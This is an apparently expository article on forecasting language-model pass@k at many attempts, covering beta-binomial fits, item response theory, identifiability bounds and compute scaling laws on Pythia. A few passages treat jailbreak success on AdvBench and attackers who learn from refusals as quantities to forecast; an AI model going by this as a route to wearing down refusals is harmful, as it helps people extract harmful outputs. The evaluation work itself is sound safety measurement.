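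### How accurate the forecasts were

Kazdan and colleagues tested the method on existing data with 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems. The main benchmarks were CodeContests, MATH and AdvBench, a set of harmful requests where "success" means the model complied. They gave each method an average of 1 to 100 samples per problem and compared its predictions for k up to 1,000 with the scores from all 10,000 attempts. The main comparison used 10,000 samples per benchmark, or about 78 per problem for a benchmark with 128 problems.

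Their method came closest to the true curve across models and benchmarks, and for some models its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the others'. But it differed from the other methods both in using a beta-binomial fit and in sampling adaptively rather than sampling every problem equally. The team acknowledges that the benefit of the sampling rule is hard to isolate on the real data.

A simulation did separate the two. It used 64 problems with p spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 256 samples in total. The table shows the square root of the mean squared error for pass@1000:

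| Method | Equal sampling | Adaptive sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Beta-binomial fit | 0.4 points | 0.2 points |
| Binned beta fit | 17.4 points | 5.1 points |

This test favours the beta-binomial method because an even spread is Beta(1, 1), which fits the method's assumption exactly. The true pass@1000 is also about 99.9%, so always predicting 100% would be off by only about 0.3 points. The result is good evidence that the binned fit fails with four samples per problem, but weak evidence that the beta-binomial method can forecast a difficult case.

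As the number of samples grows, the beta-binomial forecast converges to the value for the best-fitting Beta distribution, which Kazdan and colleagues note can differ from the true score. They also tested a version with an adjustable upper limit on p, which did not improve the predictions, and one that assigns p = 0 to a share of the problems.

For safety evaluations, 10,000 attempts per problem are too few to check forecasts that depend on success probabilities below about one in 10,000, and developers with very large numbers of users care about much larger k. The method also assumes that each attempt starts afresh, so an attacker who learns from each refusal could succeed sooner than it predicts.

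### Borrowing information from other problems and models

A fitted distribution can also forecast results on individual problems. Suppose Beta(0.35, 3.15) describes a benchmark and the model has failed 16 times on one of its problems. The updated distribution for that problem is Beta(0.35, 19.15), which gives a 75% chance of at least one success in another 1,000 attempts. The uniform prior from the earlier section on Bayesian methods would give 98%, because it gives very hard problems little weight.

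Verine and colleagues estimated a benchmark's pass@k by averaging such forecasts over all its tasks, and tested this on CodeContests, HumanEval and MBPP. They also considered a zero-inflated prior, which includes a separate share of impossible problems, and found it particularly informative where many success probabilities are near zero.

The assumption about impossible problems can greatly change a forecast. If a fifth of the problems in the example were impossible and the rest followed Beta(0.35, 3.15), the chance of solving the problem with 16 failed attempts would drop from 75% to 51%. Sixteen samples are far too few to distinguish an impossible problem from one with p = 0.00001. Verine and colleagues also propose a diagnostic, ΔPass, for judging whether more sampling is likely to help. They say its interpretation depends on how well the fitted prior approximates the tasks.

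Results from other models are another source of information. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, adapt item response theory, which test designers use to compare people who have answered different exam questions. It gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty z. In the simplest version, the success probability is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(z − θ))

If a question's difficulty is 7 units above a model's ability, p is 0.0009 and pass@1000 is 60%. For a model whose ability is 2 units higher, p is 0.0067 and pass@1000 is 99.9%. An evaluator who already knows the questions' difficulties from earlier models' results needs to estimate only the new model's ability, mostly from questions the model sometimes gets right. The formula then gives p even for questions the new model has never solved.

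To test this, Truong and colleagues collected 2,500 samples from each of 12 models on 120 questions from four benchmarks. They estimated the questions' difficulties from eight models and predicted the curves of the other four from 50 samples per question, repeating this for 100 random splits. For nearly every combination of model and benchmark, the predicted −log(pass@k) was closer to the truth than the plug-in estimate from the same samples. A model's ability estimated on AIME 2024 also predicted its curve on AIME 2025, without any attempts at the 2025 problems.

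The plug-in estimate is easy to beat because it is too low on average. Truong and colleagues also removed questions with extremely low success rates because these do little to distinguish the models. But pass@k at large k depends on those questions, so the test leaves out the hardest part of the task. The team calls its evidence preliminary.

The method also assumes that problems keep their relative difficulty from one model to the next, but reinforcement learning can change it. In Yang's experiments, for example, the base model solved the two AIME problems equally often, but the trained model usually solved one and never the other. In the simplest item-response model, two problems that are equally hard for one model are equally hard for every other, so no value of θ can fit the trained model's results on both.

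### Identical counts, different futures

Singh and Singh proved in September 2026 that if nothing is assumed about the shape of the difficulty distribution, the counts generally determine only a range of scores for k above n. Testing more problems cannot shrink this range to a single value.

The argument starts from the share of problems with c successes in n attempts, which is the average of C(n, c) · p^c · (1 − p)^(n − c) over the benchmark. This expression has no power of p above pⁿ, so the shares determine only the first n moments of the distribution of p. Pass@k for k above n also depends on higher moments. Adding problems makes the estimates of the first n moments more precise, but only more samples per problem can determine higher ones.

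A small case shows how two benchmarks can look identical. On one, p is spread evenly between 0 and 1. On the other, half the problems have p = 0.211 and half have p = 0.789. If an evaluator draws three samples per problem, each benchmark has 25% of problems with no successes, 25% with one, 25% with two and 25% with three. No number of problems would reveal which benchmark is which, but their failure rates separate as k grows:

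| Attempts (k) | p spread evenly | p = 0.211 or 0.789 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 25% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 4.7% |
| 100 | 1.0% | less than one in ten billion |

Singh and Singh construct such a pair for 64 samples per problem. One distribution is again an even spread, with a failure rate of 1/(k + 1). The other has a limited number of values of p, chosen so that all the counts agree with those of the first, and its failure rate eventually falls exponentially. Someone with 64 samples per problem therefore cannot tell from the counts alone whether the curve will follow a power law.

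Knowing the exponent of the power law would not determine the failure rate at large k either. In another of their pairs, both distributions have the same counts at n = 64 and the same exponent, but at large k one failure rate is five times the other. They also give a pair with identical counts but different exponents, 1 and 2. A published exponent fitted to small k therefore depends on the fitted formula as well as on the data.

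In some cases, the counts do determine the whole curve. If an evaluator draws two samples per problem over an unlimited number of problems and never sees exactly one success on a problem, every p must be 0 or 1. The theorem applies to counts pooled over problems drawn at random from a population. For a fixed list of named problems, each p could in principle be found from the probabilities of its own counts, but a single set of 16 attempts gives only a rough estimate of those probabilities.

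### How wide the range is on real benchmarks

To find out how much this matters in practice, Singh and Singh used the published samples of Brown and colleagues. They took the success rate over 10,000 attempts as each problem's true p and calculated what an evaluator would see with 16 samples per problem and an unlimited number of such problems. They then computed the lowest and highest failure rates at k = 1,000 that would fit those counts:

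| Benchmark and model | Failure at k = 16 | Failure at k = 1,000 | Possible range from n = 16 | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 33.1% | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 183 |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 19.3% | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 2,612 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 0.8% | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 2.2 |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 84.2% | 71.3% | 50.3% to 77.5% | 1.5 |

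These ranges can also be judged by their width in percentage points. CodeContests has the smallest ratio, but its pass@1000 could be anywhere from 22.5% to 49.7%, a gap of 27 points. For the 70B model on MATH, the ratio is over 2,600, but the score could only vary between 92.4% and almost 100%. The width is more useful to someone who wants to know how many problems the model will solve, while someone fitting scaling laws to −log(pass@k) needs the ratio.

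With 64 samples per problem, the ranges are much narrower. On MATH, they run from 6.6% to 6.8% for the smaller model and from 3.1% to 3.2% for the larger one. On GSM8K, the range practically disappears because one problem, which the model solved in 13 of 10,000 attempts, accounts for all the failures at k = 1,000. The model solved every other problem more than 20% of the time, so the counts clearly separate that problem from the rest.

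However, a real evaluation can't achieve these narrow ranges, because they require the exact share of problems with each count. For n = 64, the calculations needed more than 50 decimal digits in two of the four cases, but a benchmark of 128 problems gives each share to only about one or two digits.

Most of the difficulty in predicting the score comes from problems with p between about 1/k and 1/n, which 16 attempts rarely solve and 1,000 usually do. A large share of such problems is a reason for caution, but it does not determine how wide the range is. In one set of artificial benchmarks, Singh and Singh kept the nine hardest problems the same and changed only the 119 easy ones, which changed the relative width of the range at n = 16 by a factor of 28.

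### Testing the beta-binomial forecast

Singh and Singh also fitted the beta-binomial model to the same data. They first had to decide what p to assign to a problem with no successes in 10,000 attempts. One treatment takes the observed rate at face value, so p is zero. The other, Jeffreys smoothing, adds half a success and half a failure to every count, which gives such a problem a p of 0.00005. The smoothed treatment produced these failure rates at k = 1,000, with the forecasts fitted to 64 samples per problem:

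| Benchmark and model | From 10,000 attempts (95% interval) | Beta-binomial forecast |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6.6% (6.0% to 7.1%) | 8.7% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 3.0% (2.7% to 3.4%) | 4.3% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 0.21% (0.09% to 0.38%) | 0.001% |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 68.1% (67.0% to 69.1%) | 72.3% |

All four forecasts fall outside their intervals. Three are too pessimistic about the model, by 1.3 to 4.2 points. The GSM8K forecast is too optimistic, and even the lower end of its interval is more than 85 times as high as the forecast. A Beta distribution that fits more than a hundred easy problems assigns almost no probability to a single very hard one.

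The GSM8K forecast of pass@1000 is off by only 0.2 points, the smallest error of the four. It would be the best forecast by the mean squared error that Kazdan and colleagues use, but it is by far the worst on a logarithmic scale. An evaluator should choose the measure of error before judging a forecasting method, because when scores are high, a small error in the score can be a large relative error in the failure rate.

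The treatment of unsolved problems matters most on CodeContests, where 87 of the 140 problems had no success in 10,000 attempts. Setting p = 0.00005 for these problems gives each a 5% chance of being solved within 1,000 attempts, which lowers the benchmark's failure rate by about 3 points. Setting p to zero instead gives a failure rate of 71.3%, which the forecast seems to match well. Singh and Singh attribute part of this agreement to the choice of zero. The data cannot show which treatment is right.

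This test paired the beta-binomial model with equal sampling rather than the adaptive rule. That rule would have helped find the one hard problem in GSM8K by sending it most of the attempts. Even then, a single Beta distribution might fit that problem badly. Singh and Singh recommend judging the sampling rule and the forecast together when the assumed distribution may be wrong.

Forecasts can still be useful despite the theorem, and Singh and Singh do not claim otherwise. A Beta distribution or a power law can be close enough to the truth to predict well. An evaluator can check this by hiding part of the data, for example by fitting either one to 16 samples per problem and comparing its prediction for 200 attempts with the measured score. A close match supports the forecast for that kind of benchmark and that range of k. It is weaker support for a prediction at 10,000 attempts, because it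 doesn't prove that the fitted distribution is correct for success rates near zero.

### A bound that needs no distribution

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a paper about error bars on small benchmarks, recommends a hierarchical Bayesian model for the uncertainty in a benchmark's pass@k but leaves open how to construct a conventional confidence interval. Milletarì and Kundu have since given standard errors for k up to n, the number of attempts sampled per problem. For larger k, Singh and Singh offer an interval that uses only the number of problems with no successes.

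The evaluator first computes a 95% confidence interval for the share of problems that n attempts leave unsolved, using the Clopper–Pearson method, which is exact for counts of this kind. If the interval runs from L to U, then the failure rate at k attempts lies between

L^(k/n) and U

with at least 95% confidence. The upper limit holds because extra attempts can never make a solved problem unsolved. The lower limit comes from Jensen's inequality, and describes the case in which all problems are equally hard, so that failures disappear as fast as possible.

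For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH with 16 samples per problem, the typical interval for the failure rate at k = 1,000 runs from nearly zero to 41.7%. This gives a lower bound of 58% on pass@1000, while the actual score is about 93%. On CodeContests, the lower bound is 10% and the actual score is about 29%. The interval is valid for any difficulty distribution, as long as the problems are a random sample and the attempts are independent, but this generality makes it very wide.

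The interval is least helpful in tests for dangerous capabilities, where the evaluator wants to show that pass@k will stay low. Suppose a model fails all 16 attempts at each of 100 tasks. L is then 0.025^(1/100), or 96.4%, and L^(1000/16) is 10%. Even after 1,600 failures, the interval still extends to a pass@1000 of 90%, which is the score the model would get if every task had a p of about 0.0023. To rule this out, the evaluator needs more attempts, more tasks, or a reason to believe that the tasks differ in difficulty.

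Measuring pass@1000 directly can take fewer than 1,000 attempts per problem. An evaluator who wants only that score can stop sampling a problem at its first success or after 1,000 failures. The fraction of problems solved is then an unbiased estimate of pass@1000. On the Beta(0.35, 3.15) benchmark, this takes about 194 attempts per problem on average. The saving is small on a benchmark such as CodeContests, where most problems use all 1,000 attempts, and there is none for a model that never succeeds.

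### Reporting an extrapolated score

Singh and Singh propose a standard that keeps three kinds of result apart:

- A direct estimate covers k up to n and needs at least k samples for every problem.
- A possible range covers larger k and includes every score compatible with the counts, or a confidence interval that allows for the limited number of problems.
- A model-based forecast gives a single value for larger k, along with the assumed distribution and its accuracy on data that the fit did not use.

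For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, the direct estimate from 16 samples would be a pass@16 of 66.9%. Pass@1000 could range from 83.2% to 99.9% if the share of problems with each number of correct samples were known exactly. A report would put a beta-binomial forecast on a separate line, labelled as conditional on success rates following a Beta distribution. It would also list the exponent of a power law separately, because a reader could otherwise mistake it for a measured property of the model.

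The report should also describe how the evaluator distributed the samples, and record the prompt, the token limit, the software that extracts the answer and the verifier. Each of these can change the success probability p. A forecast for k = 1,000 made with one token limit is a poor guide to results with another, and the error can grow with k. Doubling p from 0.001 to 0.002 raises pass@1 by only 0.1 percentage points, but raises pass@1000 from 63% to 86%.

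## How the number of attempts changes a pretraining scaling law

The forecasts so far kept the model fixed and added attempts. Developers also want to predict what a larger model will score at a fixed k before they pay to train it. Schaeffer and colleagues, whose formula for −log(pass@k) appeared in the opening section, studied how the choice of k affects such forecasts. A larger k made the scaling law steeper, and on one of two benchmarks it removed the plateau, but it did not make the forecasts more accurate by the study's own measure.

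### The experiment

The study uses Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Each model was trained on 300 billion tokens of The Pile, a public text collection. Pythia's developers saved copies of each model, called checkpoints, during training. Schaeffer and colleagues used eight per size, leaving out some heavily overtrained checkpoints that earlier work had found abnormal. Using checkpoints avoids the compute needed for separate smaller training runs, though the team expects that more carefully controlled runs would give better results.

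To put all the checkpoints on one scale, they estimated each one's training compute as C ≈ 6 · N · D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For the largest model, this gives 6 × 12 billion × 300 billion, or 2.16 × 10^22 floating-point operations (FLOPs). The checkpoints trained with the least compute used roughly 1/100,000 as much.

Each checkpoint attempted 128 randomly chosen problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH, at temperature 1.0. The team drew at least 2^14 (16,384) samples per problem. If fewer than ten succeeded, they kept sampling until the tenth success or until they had 2^15 samples. The Codex estimator therefore gives every score up to k = 10,000 without extrapolating in k. Stopping at the tenth success makes the observed success rate overstate p, as the section on estimation explains, but here by at most about 8%.

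The sampling took less compute than the paper reports. The appendix gives at least 81,000 hours on A100 chips for GSM8K, but the calculation uses 320,000 samples per problem, while the accompanying text gives 32,000. With 32,000, the total is about 8,100 hours, or roughly $11,000 at the lowest rental price listed.

### How k changes the compute law

The simplest of the three laws in the study uses only training compute:

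−log(pass@k) = E0 + C0 / C^α

OpenAI had used this form to forecast GPT-4's score on coding problems. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted E0, C0 and α separately for each k. On GSM8K, the irreducible error E0 fell from about 2 at k = 1 to nearly zero by k = 100. The exponent α rose from about 0.12 to about 0.38 according to their online summary, though the paper's text gives the upper value as 0.325.

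Ten times the compute therefore cuts the reducible term, C0 / C^α, by 24% at k = 1. The cut is 58% with an exponent of 0.38 and 53% with an exponent of 0.325.

At k = 1, the plateau E0 further weakens the effect of compute. The fitted law predicts a negative log pass rate of about 4.1 for Pythia-12B, of which E0 accounts for 2.0. Ten times the compute would lower the total to 3.6, raising pass@1 from 1.7% to 2.8%. At k = 10,000, the fitted C0 is about 780,000 and the exponent is 0.325, so the law predicts 0.043 for the same model, or a score of 96%. Ten times the compute would halve the remaining failures and bring the score to 98%.

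The prefactor C0 grows from about 1,000 at k = 1 to 780,000 at k = 10,000, even though the reducible, compute-dependent part of the error falls from about 4.0 to 0.25 for a model trained with 10^20 FLOPs. C0 is the value of that part for a model trained with a single FLOP, far outside the data. A steeper line through the data reaches a higher value when extended back to that point, so most of the growth in C0 is a side effect of the larger exponent.

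The law gets steeper because larger models gain more from additional attempts. In the curves fitted to MATH earlier, b was about twice as large for Pythia-12B as for Pythia-70M, so the gap between the two models widens on a logarithmic scale as k grows. Pythia-12B used about 170 times as much training compute, and from this ratio one can work out an exponent at each k:

| | k = 1 | k = 100 | k = 10,000 |
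|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, −log(pass@k) | 8.03 | 3.35 | 1.40 |
| Pythia-12B, −log(pass@k) | 4.11 | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| Implied exponent in compute | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.45 |

These exponents rise with k much like the ones Schaeffer and colleagues fitted on GSM8K, although they come from only two models on a different benchmark and assume no irreducible error. A steeper compute law at large k and a steeper attempts curve for large models are two descriptions of the same pattern.

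### Why the plateau disappears on GSM8K but not on MATH

Taken literally, E0 corresponds to the score of a model with unlimited training compute. An E0 of 2 at k = 1 means a pass@1 of e^(−2), or 13.5%. How E0 changes at larger k depends on how the model's successes are spread across problems. If the model had a 13.5% chance of solving each problem on every attempt, its pass@10 would be 77% and its pass@100 almost 100%, so E0 would fall almost to zero. If it always solved 13.5% of the problems and never solved the others, E0 would remain at 2 for every k.

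The GSM8K fits resemble the case where the model has some chance of solving each problem. Schaeffer and colleagues say that E0 falls roughly exponentially with the number of attempts, and they connect this to the exponential fall in the chance of failing a single problem on every attempt. That explanation works for a whole benchmark only if very hard problems are rare.

On MATH, E0 is still about 0.45 at k = 10,000, which would cap the score at 64% however much compute went into training and leave 46 of the 128 problems unsolved. MATH is harder than GSM8K, so a larger remainder is plausible, but the cap is probably too low even for Pythia. The curve fitted to the samples from Brown and colleagues put Pythia-12B at 87% on MATH with 10,000 attempts. The two experiments may have used different problems and prompts, so their scores need not match exactly, but a limit for unlimited compute should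 not be 23 points below the estimate for an existing model.

### Parameters and tokens

Two models with the same compute can differ a lot, because one may be large and have read little text while the other is small and has read much more. The second law therefore separates the two:

−log(pass@k) = E0 + N0 / N^β + D0 / D^γ

Here N0 and D0 are prefactors, and β and γ are the exponents for parameters and tokens. All five fitted values depend on k. On GSM8K, this law fit the checkpoints more closely than the compute law did at every k, though its error was comparatively large for the checkpoint trained with the most compute.

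Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the compute law follows from this one if developers always divide their compute in the best way:

1. For a fixed C, more parameters mean fewer tokens, because D = C / (6N).
2. At the best division, moving a little compute from tokens to parameters gains as much as it loses. In symbols, β · N0 / N^β = γ · D0 / D^γ.
3. The two terms therefore stay in a fixed proportion as C grows. This requires N to grow as C^(γ/(β+γ)) and D as C^(β/(β+γ)).
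4. Both terms then shrink as C^(−α), with α = βγ / (β + γ). Their sum has the form C0 / C^α, and E0 is unchanged.

For example, if β and γ are both 0.3, α is 0.15, and a developer with ten times the compute should use about 3.2 times as many parameters and tokens. If β is 0.4 and γ is 0.2, α is 0.13, and the number of tokens should grow faster than the number of parameters. A developer who kept the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed would eventually get an exponent of only 0.1, half the smaller of β and γ.

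For models that do not use the best division, the proof gives an exact penalty. If a model has r times the optimal number of parameters for its compute, its reducible term is larger than necessary by the factor

γ/(β + γ) · r^(−β) + β/(β + γ) · r^γ

With β = γ = 0.3, using twice the optimal number of parameters increases the term by only 2%, and using ten times the optimal number increases it by 25%.

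Most Pythia checkpoints are far from the best division of compute between parameters and tokens, because every model size was trained on the same 300 billion tokens. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani et al., 2025) follows earlier work on pretraining loss and treats 20 tokens per parameter as close to optimal. The final checkpoint of Pythia-12B was trained on 25 tokens per parameter, and that of Pythia-70M on about 4,300. If 20 is also the best ratio for pass@k, and β and γ are 0.3, the reducible term for Pythia-70M is 34% larger than it would be with the best division of the same compute. That division would reach Pythia-70M's score with a seventh of the compute.

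The proof implies that the compute law and the parameters-and-tokens law should have the same E0. On GSM8K at k = 1, however, the estimate is about 2 for the compute law, which limits pass@1 to 13.5%, and 3.87 for the parameters-and-tokens law, which limits it to 2.1%. The estimates also reach zero at different values of k, near 100 for the compute law and near 300 for the parameters-and-tokens law.

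The proof covers only models whose compute is divided optimally between parameters and data, so the mismatch does not refute it. Compute is divided well in some Pythia models and badly in others, and the constants of a compute law fitted to all of them absorb some of the penalty for dividing it badly. The mismatch is still a good reason to distrust both values of E0 as measurements of anything outside the fit.

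### The likelihood of a reference solution

Many benchmarks come with a worked solution for each problem. A language model assigns a probability to each token of such a solution, and the product of these probabilities is the probability that the model would write exactly that text. This probability is tiny, but computing it requires no sampling, and it changes smoothly even when a model almost never solves the problem. If a solution has 100 tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, the negative natural logarithm of its probability is 69. For a slightly better model with 0.6 per token, it is 51.

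Schaeffer and colleagues used this to build a law that contains neither compute nor model size:

−log(pass@k) = ξ0 + K0 · [−log(GoldProb)]^κ

GoldProb is the probability of the reference solution, averaged over the problems. The parameters ξ0, K0 and κ again depend on k. As k grew, the constant ξ0 fell towards zero and the exponent κ increased, as in the other laws. This law fit the points more closely than the compute law did.

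The definition of GoldProb averages the probabilities themselves, although the text often refers to log-likelihoods, and the two averages can differ greatly. If a benchmark has two solutions with negative log-probabilities of 20 and 60, their average is 40, but the negative logarithm of the average probability is 20.7, because the more likely solution determines almost the entire result. GoldProb therefore depends mainly on the few reference solutions to which the model assigns the highest probabilities, which will often be the shortest.

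The team was surprised that the law worked, because a model can reach a correct answer through a huge number of different texts, and the benchmark's solution need not resemble any that the model would write. They also ask whether the relationship would hold if developers trained models to improve this quantity. Memorisation is an obvious danger, since a model that has seen the solutions would assign them very high probability.

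### How far ahead the laws could predict

Schaeffer and colleagues backtested the forecasts by fitting each law only to checkpoints below a compute limit, then predicting −log(pass@k) for the fully trained Pythia-12B. They repeated this with progressively higher limits. The relative error is the absolute difference between the predicted and true −log(pass@k), divided by the true value, so 0.1 means the prediction was off by 10%.

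With the compute law on GSM8K, the error stopped falling once the fit included checkpoints close enough to the target:

| k | Compute needed in the fit, as a share of the target's | Relative error after that |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1% | about 0.1 |
| 100 | about 1% | about 0.1 |
| 10,000 | about 3% | below 1 |

A fully trained Pythia-160M uses 1.3% of the target's compute and Pythia-410M uses 3.4%, according to the formula for training compute. Models of about these sizes were enough to forecast the 12-billion-parameter target. Forecasts based only on checkpoints that used less compute had larger errors, and their fitted constants had not yet stabilized.

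The parameters-and-tokens law needed checkpoints trained with about 0.3% to 1% of the target model's compute. It predicted slightly better than the compute law at small k, but this advantage disappeared at larger k. It fit the models trained with less compute more closely, but this barely improved its prediction for the model trained with the most.

The reference-likelihood law was more stable than the others. On GSM8K, its constants were close to their final values at every k, even when the fit included only checkpoints that used about 100,000 times less compute than the target. They were less stable on MATH. Its predictions were about as accurate as those of the other laws, slightly better at small k and slightly worse at large k.

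Even with stable constants, a developer who wants to predict pass@k for a future model needs that model's GoldProb, which nobody can measure before the model is trained. The developer must first predict GoldProb from compute and then use it to predict pass@k, so errors in the first prediction carry over into the second.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, tested a two-step forecast of this kind on Delphi, a family of models built for scaling experiments. Its largest model, trained with 10^23 FLOPs, solves 25.9% of GSM8K with one attempt. They predicted how well that model would predict the reference solutions, and from this its accuracy. When they fitted both steps to smaller models, the forecast was close to zero and missed by 16 to 24 percentage points. Adding stronger models from outside the family fixed the link between likelihood and accuracy. Even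 then, small errors in the predicted likelihood produced large errors in accuracy when the fit left out enough of the larger models.

This is evidence against long-range forecasts from likelihoods at k = 1, though the methods differ. Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to accuracies near zero, estimated from at most 64 attempts per problem and training run. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the logarithms of scores based on at least 16,384 attempts per problem, which can reveal differences between models that all score below 1%. Nobody has shown that this extra detail would make the two-step forecast accurate.

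Krajewski and colleagues also compared the two approaches, using single-attempt scores. Predicting accuracy directly from compute gave an average error of 1.5 percentage points, while predicting a likelihood first and then converting it to accuracy gave 4.4 or 4.7, depending on the formula used for the conversion.

### Why the error looks worst at 10,000 attempts

At k = 10,000 on GSM8K, the compute law had the highest relative error of the three, even though it has no plateau and a steep slope, which should make it easy to extend. Much of that error comes from dividing by a number close to zero.

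If the true pass rate is 5%, its negative logarithm is 3.00, and a 10% error in forecasting that logarithm gives 2.70 or 3.30, which correspond to pass rates of 6.7% and 3.7%. If the true pass rate is 95%, its negative logarithm is only 0.051, and a 90% error gives 0.097 or 0.005, which correspond to pass rates of 90.7% and 99.5%.

| True pass rate | Relative error in −log(pass@k) | Forecast pass rate | Error in points |
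|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 3.7% or 6.7% | 1.3 or 1.7 |
| 95% | 90% | 90.7% or 99.5% | 4.3 or 4.5 |

The relative error is nine times larger in the second row, but the error in points is only about three times larger. The forecast at 95% is off by about 5% of the true score, while the forecast at 5% is off by 26% to 35% of it.

The backtest had a similar contrast. The fitted constants imply that Pythia-12B scores about 1.7% on GSM8K at k = 1, where a 10% error means a forecast between 1.1% and 2.5%. At k = 10,000 the implied score is about 96%, and an error just below 1 means a forecast between 92% and 100%. The paper says only that this error levelled off below 1, so the actual forecast may have been much closer to 96%.

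Forecast errors can also be larger when the law is steep. By the fitted laws, a naive forecast that Pythia-12B would score the same as a model with 3% of its compute would have a relative error of about 0.26 at k = 1 and 2.1 at k = 10,000. An error of 0.1 at k = 1 and an error of 1 at k = 10,000 are therefore both less than half the naive forecast's error at the same k.

The right measure of error depends on the purpose, as it does with forecasts for more attempts, so no single measure can determine which k is easier to predict. When scores are near 100%, the relative error depends on only a few problems. At a score of 96%, only about five of the 128 problems are unsolved, so solving one more or one fewer changes −log(pass@k) by roughly a fifth.

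Schaeffer and colleagues call k a lever for controlling how predictable performance is. But changing k also changes the quantity being forecast, so an accurate prediction of pass@10,000 is little help to someone whose users will take the model's first answer.

### Whether 13.5% is a real limit

The scaling law fitted to the Pythia models does not accurately predict the scores of some later models. The largest Delphi model, trained with less than five times the compute of Pythia-12B, scores 25.9% on GSM8K with one attempt. The law predicts 2.4% for that amount of compute.

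Krajewski and colleagues obtained much higher scores with even less compute. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters, fitted a law to those trained with the least compute, and predicted the scores of the rest, which used at most about twice the compute of Pythia-12B. On GSM8K, the average error was 5.6 percentage points, or 9.7% of the score, which implies that the models whose scores they predicted solved roughly 58% of the problems.

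Much of the difference comes from the training data. A tenth of the tokens in that experiment came from a collection of worked maths problems. Models that the same team trained only on C4, a collection of web text, performed no better than chance on maths and code. A fitted E0 therefore applies only to the training recipe it was fitted on.

In a more extreme example, *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* mixed copies of the MATH test set into the training data. Models trained with just one copy reached a lower loss than the irreducible error of a scaling law for the clean data.

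Even for Pythia, the evidence for a plateau at k = 1 is weak, because a curve without one fits almost as well. The table compares −log(pass@1) from the fitted compute law with a pure power law drawn through its values at 10^18 and 10^22 FLOPs:

| Training compute (FLOPs) | E0 = 2, α = 0.12 | E0 = 0, α = 0.079 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 10^20 | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| 10^22 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 10^26 | 2.8 (pass@1 of 6%) | 2.1 (pass@1 of 13%) |
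| Unlimited | 2.0 (pass@1 of 13.5%) | 0 (pass@1 of 100%) |

Between 10^18 and 10^22 FLOPs, the curves differ by at most about 3.5%, well below the 10% error in the backtest, so data in this range can hardly distinguish a limit of 13.5% from no limit. The choice of E0 also changes the exponent, so the reported rise in α from 0.12 to 0.38 is partly due to E0 disappearing.

Krajewski and colleagues left the constant out of their main laws because they reasoned that a perfect model would score 100%. They added one only to allow for mislabelled or ambiguous problems. Their version worked reasonably well at k = 1, although its error in percentage points was larger on GSM8K than on any of their other eleven benchmarks. But they fitted it only to models that scored at least five percentage points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. According to the fitted law, every Pythia checkpoint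 would score below that threshold on GSM8K at k = 1.

### One old model family

The Pythia models date from 2023 and had no further training to follow instructions or reason at length. Reinforcement learning can raise pass@1 while leaving pass@256 unchanged or lowering it, so a law fitted to pretrained checkpoints may be wrong by different amounts at different k once a model has had further training.

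Lucky guesses are a particular concern for models this small at large k, because GSM8K answers are often small whole numbers. All the Delphi models trained with less than 10^22 FLOPs scored between 0.5% and 2% with one attempt, and a model with a 0.5% chance of guessing each problem's answer on each attempt would have a pass@10,000 of almost 100%. The GSM8K solutions that Brown and colleagues read and found mostly sound came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a far stronger model than most of Pythia, and Schaeffer and colleagues report no similar check. Some of the steep improvement at large k could come from models learning which numbers are plausible answers.

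The curves contain fewer independent observations than points, because the eight checkpoints of each size come from a single training run, and a lucky or unlucky run affects all of them. Van Adrichem and colleagues measured how much this can matter by training extra copies of the smaller Delphi models with different random seeds. One of their forecasting methods had an average error of 3.3 percentage points when they averaged over seeds, and 10.2 points when they used only the original run at each compute budget.

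The backtests also have only one target on each benchmark. The many forecasts of Pythia-12B reuse most of the same checkpoints and the same final score, so they can't show how often an error of 10% would recur with another model. A developer could easily check this by predicting each medium-sized model's score from the smaller models.

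## Combining compute and attempts to forecast larger models

A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will usually fail all 20 attempts in an ordinary evaluation, and so will a model that solves it once in 100,000. Suppose that each larger model in a series is ten times as likely to solve some problem as the one before:

| Success probability | Chance of no success in 20 samples |
|---|---|
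| 0.00001 | 99.98% |
| 0.0001 | 99.8% |
| 0.001 | 98% |
| 0.01 | 82% |
| 0.1 | 12% |

An evaluator would probably record four zeros and then a success, even though the models improved steadily. With n samples, a success probability well below 1/n usually gives a measured score of zero. Researchers call abilities that seem to appear suddenly in larger models "emergent", and limited sampling alone can make an ability seem to appear this way. A forecaster who sees only zeros also has no trend to extrapolate.

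### The GPT-4 forecast

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early forecast of this kind. The company predicted GPT-4's results on HumanEval from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. It registered the predictions before training ended and used only information available before training began, which makes this a genuine forecast instead of a backtest. With C for training compute, the formula was

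average of −log(pᵢ) = A / C^α

The law covers only problems that every model in the comparison solved at least once in a large number of attempts, because lower success rates were too hard to measure. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest of the 164 problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group, which is the one shown in the published chart. Forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

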